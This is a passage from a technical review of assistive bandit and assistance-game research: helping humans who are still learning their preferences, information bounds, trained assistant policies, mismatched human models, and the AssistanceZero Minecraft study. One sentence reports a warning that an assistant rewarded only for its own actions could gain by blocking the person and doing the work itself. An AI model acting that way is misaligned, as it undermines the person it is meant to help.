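The desk example shows how slow the improvement can be. Suppose the assistant uses the square-day schedule for the learner who began with one bad day at A and one good day at B, and carries out B on all unreserved days. By day 100 the learner's average for B will be close to 0.5. They will have tried A six times, including the bad first day, and the chance that more than half of those days went well is only 53%. By day 10,000 that chance is above 99%.

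The assistant is even slower to adjust because it counts all past requests equally. If the learner changes their mind on day 300, B leads by about 300 requests. The learner could then ask for A every day for most of another year while the assistant kept setting up B, and lose about 60 in the meantime. An assistant that counted only recent requests would adjust sooner, but a few slips could mislead it more easily.

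Published bounds for better-informed players don't settle the question for short relationships either. Qi and colleagues prove an explicit bound for a player who must retry each option about once every √T rounds. With the two layouts, the bound allows roughly 5,200√T days at B, which is longer than the whole game unless the game lasts more than 27 million days, or 74,000 years. The player would almost certainly do much better, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

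Trials may also be disruptive in themselves. Suppose each one means moving furniture, which is as bad as losing three good days. Ten trials in the first 100 days would lose the equivalent of 30 good days, while staying at B for all 100 days would lose only 20. Over that period, even a learner who was certain to be stuck would do better without the schedule. The trials couldn't make up for the disruption until day 225 at the earliest. The pair is still consistent, because 3√n divided by n falls to zero, so consistency doesn't distinguish mildly disruptive trials from very disruptive ones. A guarantee that relies on repeating a trial forever is useless if the trial can do permanent damage.

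A greedy learner may do fine without forced trials when there are many options and little time. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) compares greedy choice with an upper confidence bound rule and recommends greedy choice as a serious baseline for such problems. With many options, a player who gives up on a disappointing one has plenty of others to try, so they explore without meaning to. In one of the paper's small examples, greedy choice has at least a 1% chance of failing to find the best option, but an 81% chance of having no regret after the first tries. An assistant that helps someone choose lunch for a week from a menu of fifty dishes therefore has much less reason to schedule trials than one that helps someone choose between two layouts over ten years.

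The assumption about the learner is easier to defend. In the fruit-buying experiment by Delaney and colleagues, players chose the basket that looked best to them 61% of the time, which is more often than they could have chosen any single alternative. But that figure is an average over many players and rounds, and Proposition 2 needs the condition to hold for the particular person the assistant serves. The learner must also learn from imposed trials as readily as from chosen ones. Somebody who resents the new layout and refuses to give it a fair chance would not meet this requirement.

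### When the person knows their preference each round

Stronger guarantees are possible when the person knows what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's preference may change from round to round. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and then responds. Both then see the reward, which depends on the preference and both actions.

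The difficulty is agreeing on what the actions mean. For example, a person might have a dozen possible moods and a remote control with three buttons. The assistant decides which response goes with each button, and the person presses the one that best suits their mood. Finding the three responses that suit as many moods as possible is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is hard to solve even when all the moods and their frequencies are known. If a standard conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible score. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore measure regret against 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned.

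Each player has its own algorithm. The person's algorithm uses past preferences to plan a good set of buttons and responses for both players, and rarely revises that plan. The assistant's algorithm keeps a separate record for each button and learns from the rewards which response is best. The total regret is at most the planner's regret plus the assistant's losses while it adapts to each revision. Over T rounds, it grows no faster than about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the person can communicate a new plan through a sequence of button presses. Regret then grows at about √T, and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the average.

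A person who knows their preference can tell the assistant something useful in every round, even if they wanted something else the day before. They can also calculate the reward that every other combination of moves would have produced. The greedy learner stuck at layout B doesn't know what reward A would have produced, so no code would let them convey it. When the person knows their preference, the pair only has to learn how to communicate, but when the person is still learning, somebody must also arrange the experiences that teach them what they prefer.

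The comparison is imperfect because this assistant sees the rewards. An assistant that saw the rewards in the desk problem could ignore the learner's requests and run an upper confidence bound rule by itself. In the button game, seeing the rewards isn't enough, because the assistant doesn't know whether a response that worked yesterday suits today's mood. The person must also follow a demanding algorithm, while Propositions 1 and 2 only require them to favour a certain option.

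The guarantees require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the guarantees fail if an opponent can choose each preference after seeing how the pair has played. With three possible preferences and two signals, the opponent can limit the pair to success in half the rounds, while a fixed code chosen in hindsight would have served the person in at least two thirds. The loss is then at least one sixth per round, however long they play. Real tastes aren't chosen to defeat an assistant, so this is a worst case, but it means the guarantees can't be extended to every way in which past help might affect what a person wants.

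### Results by type of person

| Person | Assistant's rule | Guarantee or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Copy every pick | Exactly the regret the person would have alone |
| Knows their tastes, with independent slips | Carry out the most frequent pick | Finite total regret, at most 2.4 for a 70/30 split and a gap of 0.2 |
| Picks the best option most often even while the assistant interferes | Carry out the most frequent pick | Consistent |
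| Greedy learner | Carry out the most frequent pick | Can stay with a worse option forever |
| ε-greedy learner | Carry out the most frequent pick | Can stay with a worse option forever, and does worse on average than alone in the desk example |
| Learner who most often picks the best-looking option | Scheduled trials at a falling rate, otherwise the most frequent pick | Consistent, but with no guarantee by any given date |
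| Sees their changing preference each round and follows a set algorithm | Learn from rewards how to respond to each action | Average regret against 63% of the best possible score falls to zero |
| Has preferences that an opponent chooses in response to past play | Any learning rule | In the worst case, loses a fixed amount per round forever |

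## Why a better learner can be harder to help

If an assistant copies every pick, the pair does exactly as well as the learner would alone, so a better learner makes a better partner. Chan and colleagues show that this can reverse when the assistant does more than copy. Under interception, a learner with a crude rule can be easier to help than one who learns well, because the crude learner's picks reveal more about the rewards.

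### A simple rule that reveals every reward

The rule is win-stay-lose-shift, which Herbert Robbins proposed in 1952 as an improvement on choosing at random. It applies when every reward is 1 or 0. The learner repeats an option that has just given a 1, and after a 0 switches to one of the others at random.

A learner who follows this rule alone never settles. Suppose again that desk layout A gives a good day 70% of the time and layout B 50%. The learner leaves A after 30% of their days there and leaves B after 50%. In the long run, the time they spend at each layout is inversely proportional to the chance of leaving it, so they spend 62.5% of their days at A and 37.5% at B. They therefore lose 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075 a day, while the ε-greedy learner eventually loses only 0.01 a day.

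The win-stay-lose-shift learner does badly because they ignore everything except the last result, but this also means that each pick reveals whether the previous day was good or bad. The assistant learns this before deciding what to set up today. It then has the same record as a player who sees the rewards, so it can follow any bandit strategy such a player could. By Proposition 5, the pair's regret with a suitable assistant equals the lowest any bandit player could achieve.

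In this new example, the assistant uses an upper confidence bound rule. It tries each layout once. After that, it adds a bonus of √(2 ln m / n) to each layout's average and sets up the layout with the higher total. Here m is the number of days so far, and n is the number of days spent at a given layout.

| Day | Learner asks for | Assistant infers | Good days known so far | Assistant sets up | Result, seen only by the learner |
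|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing | None | A | Good |
| 2 | A | Day 1 was good | A 1 of 1 | B | Bad |
| 3 | A | Day 2 was bad | A 1 of 1, B 0 of 1 | A | Bad |
| 4 | B | Day 3 was bad | A 1 of 2, B 0 of 1 | A | Good |
| 5 | A | Day 4 was good | A 2 of 3, B 0 of 1 | B | Good |
| 6 | B | Day 5 was good | A 2 of 3, B 1 of 2 | B | Bad |

The assistant overrides the learner on days 2, 4 and 5. On day 4 the learner asks for B because of one bad day, but the totals are 1.55 for A and 1.48 for B, so the assistant keeps A. On day 5 the learner is happy with A, but B has had only one trial and its total is now slightly higher, 1.67 against 1.63.

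The picks work here as reports about the previous day, and any other code the assistant understands would work equally well. For example, a learner could ask for B after every good day and A after every bad one. Alone, they would spend 58% of their time at the worse layout, but with an assistant that knows the code, they would do as well as anybody.

A more competent learner's choices reveal less about how each day went. Someone who has had 70 good days out of 100 at A and 50 out of 100 at B will sensibly ask for A again whether yesterday was good or bad. The assistant can infer their conclusion from that request, but not yesterday's result. This does little harm if the conclusion is right, since the assistant can copy it. It matters more if the learner settled too early and the assistant is trying to learn how a new trial went.

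### How much the picks must reveal

Chan and colleagues generalise this using mutual information, which measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two bits.

Suppose the assistant knows that one of two layouts, A and B, gives a good day 70% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. After a win-stay-lose-shift learner spends the first day at A, their next pick shows the assistant exactly how that day went, which is 0.97 bits of information. But the pick gives only 0.03 bits about which layout is better, because both layouts produce good and bad days.

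Proposition 6 concerns this second quantity. If the assistant's chance of carrying out an inferior option in round t is at most f(t), the picks so far must contain at least

(1 − f(t)) · log₂ N − 1

bits about which of the N options is best. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which has a simple interpretation. Imagine an informant who knows the best option and tells the assistant whatever it still needs to know.

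1. The informant first says whether the assistant's choice is right. A yes-or-no answer contains at most 1 bit.
2. If the choice is wrong, which has probability e, the informant names the right option among the other N − 1. That takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits.
3. The assistant's remaining uncertainty after seeing the picks is therefore at most 1 + e · log₂(N − 1).
4. Its uncertainty at the start was log₂ N, if every option was equally likely to be best. The picks must have supplied at least the difference, log₂ N − 1 − e · log₂(N − 1).

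Since e is at most f(t) and log₂(N − 1) is less than log₂ N, this difference is at least the bound in the proposition.

With four options and a 10% error rate, the bound is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits. With two options it is −f(t), which is never positive, so the proposition gives no useful bound for the two desk layouts. The bound is this low because the proof allows a full bit for the yes-or-no answer, which contains only 0.47 bits if the assistant is right 90% of the time. Using that figure raises the bound to 1.37 bits for four options and 0.53 for two. At about 0.03 bits a day, the assistant would need at least 18 days of results to choose between the layouts with a 10% error rate, even if the learner reported every result perfectly.

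Corollary 7 applies the same bound to the results a learner has experienced. The learner's picks can depend on which option is best only through those results, so the picks can't contain more information about the best option than about the results. The picks must therefore reveal at least as many bits about the results as Proposition 6 requires. A learner who follows a fixed timetable reveals none. The corollary doesn't apply to people who already know their tastes, because their picks can reflect the best option directly.

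The assistant also affects how much information the learner can reveal. If it never sets up layout A, even a perfectly open learner has no results from A to report. Chan and colleagues conclude that an assistant can't achieve logarithmic regret by acting on its best guess in every round. It has to make sure every option gets enough trials.

### Information and regret in simulations

These bounds give the minimum information that success requires, but they don't guarantee that an assistant with more information will do better. Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated learners who faced the same four-option problem as in the inference experiment, but for 50 rounds and with help from a neural network trained for the particular learner.

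For each learner, they measured how much information the first five picks contained about the best option, and compared this with the pair's total regret. The correlation was −0.82 across twelve learners, so more informative learners tended to have lower regret with help. This is strong support, although most of the learners were variants of two rules. The measurement also reflects the assistant's behaviour, because the assistant was already choosing what the learner experienced in those rounds.

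With help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to imperfect training of the assistant. Help increased this learner's total reward by 3.75, but a Thompson sampler's by only 0.60. The win-stay-lose-shift learner had more room to improve, since these figures imply a regret of about 7.3 without help.

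More deterministic learners were generally easier to help. Chan and colleagues cut the ε-greedy learner's share of random picks from 10% to zero in one set of variants, and in another made Thompson samplers less random by averaging several draws before each choice. When a random learner makes an unexpected pick, the assistant can't tell whether they have changed their mind or are experimenting. But if the learner is deterministic, any change in their picks must come from something they experienced.

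Random picks help a learner who is alone avoid getting stuck. When an assistant arranges the trials, the randomness mostly hides what the learner has found out. This is the main reason a rule that works well for a learner alone can work less well with help.

### When the learner has to live with the pick

Proposition 5 relies on interception, which lets the assistant learn from a pick without carrying it out. If the learner and the assistant take turns instead, the learner's picks always stand. Suppose the assistant has worked out that A is better and sets it up on all its own days. After the 30% of those days that go badly, the win-stay-lose-shift learner chooses B, which is worse by 0.2 on average. For as long as they take turns, this loses an average of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on each of the learner's days, or 0.03 a day overall.

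The assistant also misses half of the results, because each of the learner's picks reveals only how the previous day went, and the assistant always made the previous day's choice. In the preemptive form, the assistant can learn a day's result only by letting the learner choose the next day. To learn every result, it would have to defer every day, which would leave the learner on their own.

Chan and colleagues found that assistants could still help win-stay-lose-shift learners in both forms, but that the rule became much less appealing. More deterministic learners remained easier to help.

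### Whether people's choices are this informative

An assistant can infer from a learner's picks which days were good only if it knows the learner's rule for picking. Suppose it assumes win-stay-lose-shift, but the learner switches after a good day and stays after a bad one. The assistant will then record every good day as bad and every bad day as good. Layout A will appear to succeed 30% of the time and B 50%, so a competent bandit strategy will settle on B, the worse layout.

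People follow win-stay-lose-shift only loosely. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, Zid, Laurie and colleagues (2026) had 258 people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards whose odds changed over time. The players repeated their choice after 93.3% of wins but switched after only 39.2% of losses, and nobody followed the rule exactly.

We can use these averages to estimate roughly what an assistant could infer. If wins and losses are equally common, a switch follows a loss 85% of the time, but a repeat follows a win only 61% of the time, because people often stay after a loss. On average, a choice gives about 0.12 bits of information about the last result, compared with 1 bit under the exact rule. An assistant that learned one person's habits could infer more, and people may also be more consistent when the odds don't change.

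Most players in the experiment seemed to respond to how well their current deck was doing and ignore the other one. A rule of leaving when the current deck falls below some threshold fitted their behaviour better than a rule of comparing the decks. If people choose desk layouts the same way, someone who asks to switch from layout A to B may only mean that A has become disappointing, and may have no view of B.

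An assistant might instead learn the rule from data. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* that networks with one to four units often outperform classical models of how people and animals learn from rewards. This makes it risky to assume a textbook rule, but also suggests that a fairly small model could describe a learner well enough to be useful.

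### Signalling a goal that the person already knows

Chan and colleagues called it surprising that a learner who does worse alone can do better with help. But in 2026, Chan wrote in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that he found this pretty obvious. He listed acting informatively rather than optimally as a feature of the original assistance games. For example, the person who made one paperclip and one staple to guide the robot was acting informatively.

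Deliberate signals can be very effective when the person knows their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building a shape together from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the person wants the wide shape, and the person puts a block at the side. A robot that interprets this literally assumes the person is building as if alone, in which case someone who wanted the wide shape would always make this move and someone who wanted the tall one would make it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the wide shape rises only to a third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with a block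 on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial estimate for the wide shape is below a third, no move by the person can produce it.

The person can avoid this problem if both players think about how the other will interpret a move. Someone who wants the tall shape should put their block on top, because the robot can't mistake that for the wide shape. A block at the side then signals the wide shape, and a robot that expects such signals will understand it whatever it believed before. The person loses nothing by signalling in this game, because the two first moves are equally good for the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that whenever every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by using it, the pair does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly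 rational and always picks the better signal, however small its advantage.

The robot also has to be right that the person is signalling. The figures below are a new calculation of the chance of building the right shape if 20% of people want the wide one.

| | Robot interprets moves literally | Robot expects signals |
|---|---|---|
| Person builds as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person signals | 80% | 100% |

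A robot that wrongly expects signals does worst, because half of the people who want the tall shape start at the side. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that in any game with shared payoffs, a robot that expects signals from a person who isn't sending them never does better than a robot that doesn't expect them from a person who is.

They also tested this on demonstrations from an experiment with 60 people, some of whom were asked to teach a later player which coloured tiles were safe. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the safe tiles at least as accurately as the robot that expected signals. The standard model of teaching described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the robot that expected signals still did better in simulations where 70% of people taught as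 the model predicts. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in other ways too.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that responds to signals gives people more control, even if its model of them is imperfect. This is true in the block game, because nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot. But they tested the method only on models of people, and this control helps only people who know or discover which signals the robot expects.

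These results don't carry over directly to a learner, who doesn't yet know which goal to signal. Signalling is also more likely to have a downside for them, because unless the assistant intercepts the pick, the layout they choose as a signal is the only one they learn about that day.

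## Computing an intervention policy and testing it on the wrong learner

Simple rules for the assistant, such as following the most frequent pick or running scheduled trials, are easy to analyse but seldom optimal. The best policy would specify the right action after every possible history. To compute it, a designer must assume a rule for how the learner chooses. The actual learner may choose differently, and Chan and colleagues measured how much this worsens the results.

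### Tracking what the learner believes

Once the learner's rule is fixed, the assistant faces a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting in a world whose current state is hidden. Each action may change the state and produces an observation. The decision-maker keeps a probability for every possible state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and uses them to choose its next action. In the assistive bandit, the hidden state consists of the reward parameters θ and the learner's internal state, such as their memory of past results. The observations are the learner's picks.

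Suppose the assistant sets up desk layout A on the first day and initially treats every success rate as equally likely. The learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each layout and asks for the one with the higher estimate 95% of the time. If they then ask for A, the assistant can be 95% sure that the first day was good, and its estimate of A's success rate becomes 0.95 × 2/3 + 0.05 × 1/3 = 0.65. The assistant needs both the probability that the first day was good and the estimate of A's success rate, because the success rate determines how good another day at A would be, while the learner's memory determines what they will ask for next. Setting up B would change the learner's memory but not the success rates.

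Chan proved in his 2017 thesis that this reduction works for any game in which the learner follows a fixed, known rule. The resulting POMDP has |S| · |Θ| · |Φ| hidden states, where S is the set of world states, Θ the set of possible reward parameters and Φ the set of the learner's possible memories. If the person knows θ from the start, the |Φ| factor is absent. In the worst case, Φ contains every possible history of both players' actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Chan expects real people to remember much less.

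In a bandit with four options and 50 rounds, the assistant knows how often the learner has experienced each option, but not how often each one succeeded. If the counts are 12, 12, 13 and 13, there are 13 × 13 × 14 × 14 = 33,124 possible combinations of success counts. The assistant needs a probability for each combination, and the best action depends on all of these probabilities. With a noisily optimal person, the assistant would only need to count how often they picked each option.

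Computing the best rules for the learner and the assistant together is even harder, and Chan notes that it would take doubly exponential time. He also thinks it is unrealistic to model a person as coordinating perfectly with a perfect robot, which is another reason to fix the learner's rule and compute only the assistant's.

Even when the person knows their goal, exact planning is usually too slow to run during an interaction. Lazarski and Fisac use a shortcut that plans as if the robot will know the goal for certain after the current step. The shortcut is exact in their block game, where one move can reveal the goal. It would work badly for a learner, because a plan that assumes the rewards will be known after the current step assigns no value to running a trial to learn them.

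In his thesis, Chan also tested a planner called POMCP, which simulates many possible futures before each action and represents its beliefs with a sample of possible hidden states. It solved the game of tea and coffee with a sample of 500. In a bandit with four options and a sample of 2,000, it helped only the win-stay-lose-shift learner and made the other four types worse off. Chan suspects that the much larger range of possible rewards caused this.

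### Training on simulated learners

The alternative is to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers forward from one round to the next, so that its choices can depend on the whole history. Nobody has to write down the learner's possible beliefs or calculate their probabilities. Training adjusts the network until its memory holds whatever helps it choose well. Chan and colleagues proceed as follows:

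1. Choose a rule for the simulated learner and start with an untrained network.
2. Draw a new set of reward parameters for each game from the known prior.
3. Play the game. In each round the network receives the learner's current pick and the option it carried out last time, and gives a probability for each option. The program draws one, and the simulated learner sees the result.
4. After a batch of games, adjust the network so that choices that led to more reward than expected become more likely.
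5. Play another batch with the adjusted network, and repeat.

The network never receives a reward as an input, so after training it can assist a learner whose rewards nobody else sees. The training program can still use the rewards in step 4 because it generated them itself.

For step 4, Chan and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how much the network changes in each update. They trained each assistant on 100 batches of 5,000 simulated games, or half a million games in total, with 50 rounds per game. No assistant could get that much practice with one person, so the method depends on having a realistic simulator.

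The network's memory was essential. Chan also tried a network without memory, whose inputs were the number of times each player had taken each action, and couldn't get it to solve the drinks game adequately. A likely reason is that these counts leave out the order of the actions. Suppose the assistant has made tea once and the learner has made coffee once. If the tea came first, the coffee shows what the learner prefers, but if the coffee came first, it was a random guess.

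In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan says this approach was new at the time and has since become fairly standard. He also ran a conventional planner for hours to check whether the trained networks were optimal, and it confirmed that they were for some of the games.

### Results with the right learner

The main 2019 experiments used the same four-option problem as the inference experiment, but with 50 rounds. The best option succeeds 80% of the time on average, so always choosing it would earn 40 rewards. Choosing at random would earn 25, for a regret of 15.

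Chan and colleagues tested the same five learners and averaged the regret over 100,000 games. Help from an assistant trained on the right learner increased the total reward of all four suboptimal learners:

- win-stay-lose-shift by 3.75
- upper credible limit by 2.43
- ε-greedy by 2.13
- Thompson sampling by 0.60

The Gittins index learner had the lowest regret without help, at 3.2. Its regret rose by 0.71 with an assistant, which implies a total of about 3.9. The increase is more than a fifth of the learner's unaided regret, though Chan and colleagues call it small and attribute it to imperfect training. An assistant that copied the learner's every pick would have avoided it.

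The experiments in Chan's thesis used the preemptive form, with 15 rounds and no penalty for deferring. One type of learner, called "knowledge gradient", values each option as if exploration would stop after the next pick. The average total rewards were as follows.

| Learner | Alone | With a trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 8.48 | 9.94 |
| ε-greedy | 9.19 | 9.42 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.24 | 9.38 |
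| Knowledge gradient | 10.17 | 10.25 |
| Gittins index | 10.25 | 10.25 |

Chan calculated that a perfect player who saw the rewards would average 10.25. Help closed 82% of the gap to that average for the win-stay-lose-shift learner, but only 22% for the ε-greedy learner and 14% for the Thompson sampler. This fits the later finding that learners are easier to help when their picks reveal more about their results.

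The assistant trained on the Gittins learner almost never intervened, which is sensible because that learner already plays optimally. An assistant can more easily learn to leave the learner alone in the preemptive form, where deferring is a single action. Under interception, the network has to learn to repeat whichever option the learner picks, which may be why the 2019 assistant did some harm.

### Explore, observe, then exploit

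In the preemptive form, a trained assistant's behavior is easy to follow because it either acts or watches in every round. Chan and colleagues found that the assistant consistently starts by trying all the options equally, which gives the learner a good estimate of each. It then defers and watches what the learner picks. For the remaining rounds, it carries out the option it thinks is best. An assistant trained on a noisily optimal person skips the first phase, since that person has nothing to learn.

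The length of the watching phase depends on how reliable the learner's choices are. One of the learners in Chan's drinks game knows their preference after a single drink but makes the preferred drink only 80% of the time. The trained assistant made one drink for this learner and then watched at least two choices before taking over. A new calculation shows why, assuming that the assistant makes one drink on day one and then defers until the learner has chosen one drink more often than the other by a certain margin.

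| Lead before the assistant takes over | Chance that it serves the right drink | Expected total over 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 choice | 80% | 11.6 |
| 2 choices | 94% | 13.0 |
| 3 choices | 98% | 12.9 |

Each morning of watching is worth only 0.7, because the learner makes the right drink 80% of the time and loses 0.1 by preparing it. Waiting for a lead of two is worthwhile because it makes a permanent mistake much less likely, but waiting for a lead of three takes about two more mornings and prevents few further mistakes.

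Chan and colleagues report that help in both the preemptive and turn-taking forms reduced regret for the ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper credible limit learners. They don't list the Thompson sampler, which had gained least under interception.

### When the assistant assumes the wrong learner

All these gains depend on training the assistant on the same kind of learner it later helps. Chan and colleagues then paired each assistant from the 2019 paper with every type of person. The table shows how much each person's total reward over 50 rounds changed compared with choosing alone. The columns show the type of person the assistant trained on.

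| Actual person | ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
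| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

An assistant that assumes the person already knows their tastes harms every learner except the one who uses upper credible limits. The ε-greedy learner suffers most and would be better off by 3.95 with no help. The assistant probably does harm because it treats early, uninformed picks as reliable evidence, the same overconfidence that spoiled the inference results. For the win-stay-lose-shift learner, regret works out to about 9.2, which is 2.6 times the 3.5 with the right assistant, though Chan and colleagues describe it as double.

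An assistant that assumes an ε-greedy learner is much safer, because it helps all four suboptimal learners. If the six types in the table were equally likely, it would add 0.72 on average, the most of any column, while the assistant that assumes a noisily optimal person would lose 0.81.

Mistaking a knowledgeable person for an ε-greedy learner also does less damage than the opposite mistake. It reduces the benefit to a noisily optimal person from 1.46 to 0.24, a drop of 1.22. Treating an ε-greedy learner as noisily optimal turns a gain of 2.13 into a loss of 3.95, a drop of 6.08. If these are the only two possibilities, the assistant should treat the person as a learner whenever the probability that they are one exceeds 1.22/(1.22 + 6.08), or about one in six.

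None of the assistants helped the Gittins learner, who had little room to improve. A designer who suspected that a person was this good at learning would do best to let that person choose.

Some entries don't fit the conclusions that Chan and colleagues draw from the table. They write that an assistant designed for a Gittins learner hurts performance "across the board", but the upper credible limit learner gains 0.74 from it. They also write that modelling learning, even incorrectly, generally works better than assuming the person is noisily optimal. That is true of 16 of the 20 relevant entries. In one of the other four, the upper credible limit learner loses 1.19 with an assistant that expects win-stay-lose-shift but gains 1.28 with one that ignores learning, so assuming the wrong kind of learning can be worse than ignoring it.

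The assistant trained on the right learner isn't always the best either. The Thompson sampler and the upper credible limit learner do slightly better with an assistant trained on a different learner, and the Gittins learner loses less with one. No other assistant could do better than one that responded optimally to the learner, so some of the entries must reflect imperfect training as well as wrong assumptions.

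Chan's thesis includes a similar test for the 15-round game. He reports that more than half of the learner-assistant pairs did better than the learner alone. This is true only if the count includes assistants paired with the learner they had trained on. Of the 16 mismatched pairs, seven did better, seven did worse and two did the same. Win-stay-lose-shift learners gained at least 0.97 points from every mismatched assistant, while the largest loss for any learner was 0.29. Many of the other differences were a few hundredths of a point.

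An assistant that doesn't know what kind of learner it is helping could treat the learner's type as another hidden fact and train on a mixture of types. Chan's thesis mentions a distribution over several learner strategies as a possible version of the problem, but the assistants in both sets of experiments trained on one type at a time. Chan and colleagues leave it to future work to find groups of learners that a single assistant can help.

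### A learner who avoids risk

All the learners in these experiments judge their results accurately, but people may evaluate rewards in a biased way. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates someone who explores sensibly but weighs losses more heavily than gains and overweights rare events. These biases come from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk.

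With the settings they use, a gain of x feels like √x and a loss of x feels like −2√x. If we ignore the distortion of probabilities, an equal chance of gaining 9 or losing 1 feels like 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, even though its average is 4. The person would therefore prefer a certain gain of 1, which feels like 1.

To correct this bias, the assistant needs to know more than the person's choices. Koller and colleagues let it see which of three kinds of outcome occurs in each round, but not how much the person values it. The assistant also knows the exact form of the bias. It searches for values of the three outcomes that would lead a person with this bias to make as many of the observed choices as possible. It then removes the bias from those values and carries out the option with the highest average value.

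They tested the assistant in two problems, each with two options. The figures are average total returns over 300 games of 300 rounds.

| | Unbiased player | Risk-averse person alone | Risk-averse person with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier option is better | 100.44 | 81.98 | 84.12 |
| Safer option is better | 155.94 | 161.41 | 159.18 |

When the riskier option was better, the assistant closed only about 12% of the gap between the biased and unbiased players, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). When the safer option was better, the person's caution happened to help, and the assistant significantly reduced their return compared with playing alone. Koller and colleagues had asked whether the pair would do worse than the unbiased player in this case, and it did not.

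The assistant had the right model of the bias, so a wrong estimate of risk aversion can't explain these results. They may arise partly because the assistant treats every pick as the option that looked best to the person, although people sometimes pick an option to explore it. Koller and colleagues list errors caused by the person's exploration as a problem for future work.

### Larger problems with a known goal

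According to Chan's retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, nobody in AI safety has really built on the assistive bandit. He thinks the main reason is that assistance games never caught on. By 2022, developers had settled on the simpler method of training a reward model on people's stated preferences and then training a neural network to score well on it. This method doesn't include a person who acts alongside the system, or explicitly model that person's uncertainty about what they want. Chan believes assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and yielded few useful ideas. He is ambivalent about having narrowed his project to bandits, which made it publishable but removed much of what had interested him in the more general game.

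His verdict on usefulness covers a whole field, and others still disagree with it. The objection that assistance games are too hard to solve is easier to test, and it now looks weaker, at least for people who know their goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

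Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a recurrent network trained with PPO, essentially the method that had worked for bandits. Paired with a simulated person who completed about 71% of the house alone, this assistant built none of it. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Several adjustments raised its share to only 7%.

One of those adjustments rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by blocking the person and doing the work itself. Under a shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by taking over work the person would have done equally well.

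Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. One network estimates which block belongs at each position, what the person will do next, and how promising the situation is. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, and the network learns from the results. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, so the benefit came from what the network had learned.

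They also had to choose a realistic simulated person, so they compared eight models with real players, who had built 42% of the house after five minutes. Models trained purely to earn reward had built 96% or 97% by then and predicted people's actions poorly. A model trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions by five people predicted actions well but had built only 17%. A model that combined imitation with planning had built 44% and predicted actions almost as well. Assistants trained on the combined models also tended to work best with other simulated people.

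In the final test, real people needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a network trained to imitate one. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

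The theory of assisting people who know their goal has also advanced. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that algorithms like AssistanceZero succeed in practice but have not been proven to learn optimal play. They present their own algorithms for repeated games, which come with guarantees.

The participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study didn't have to learn what they wanted, because they saw the finished house as a transparent outline over the game. Removing a block was therefore good evidence that it didn't belong there. Someone still deciding what kind of house they want might remove the same block to see how the wall looks without it.

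## Suggestions the person can refuse

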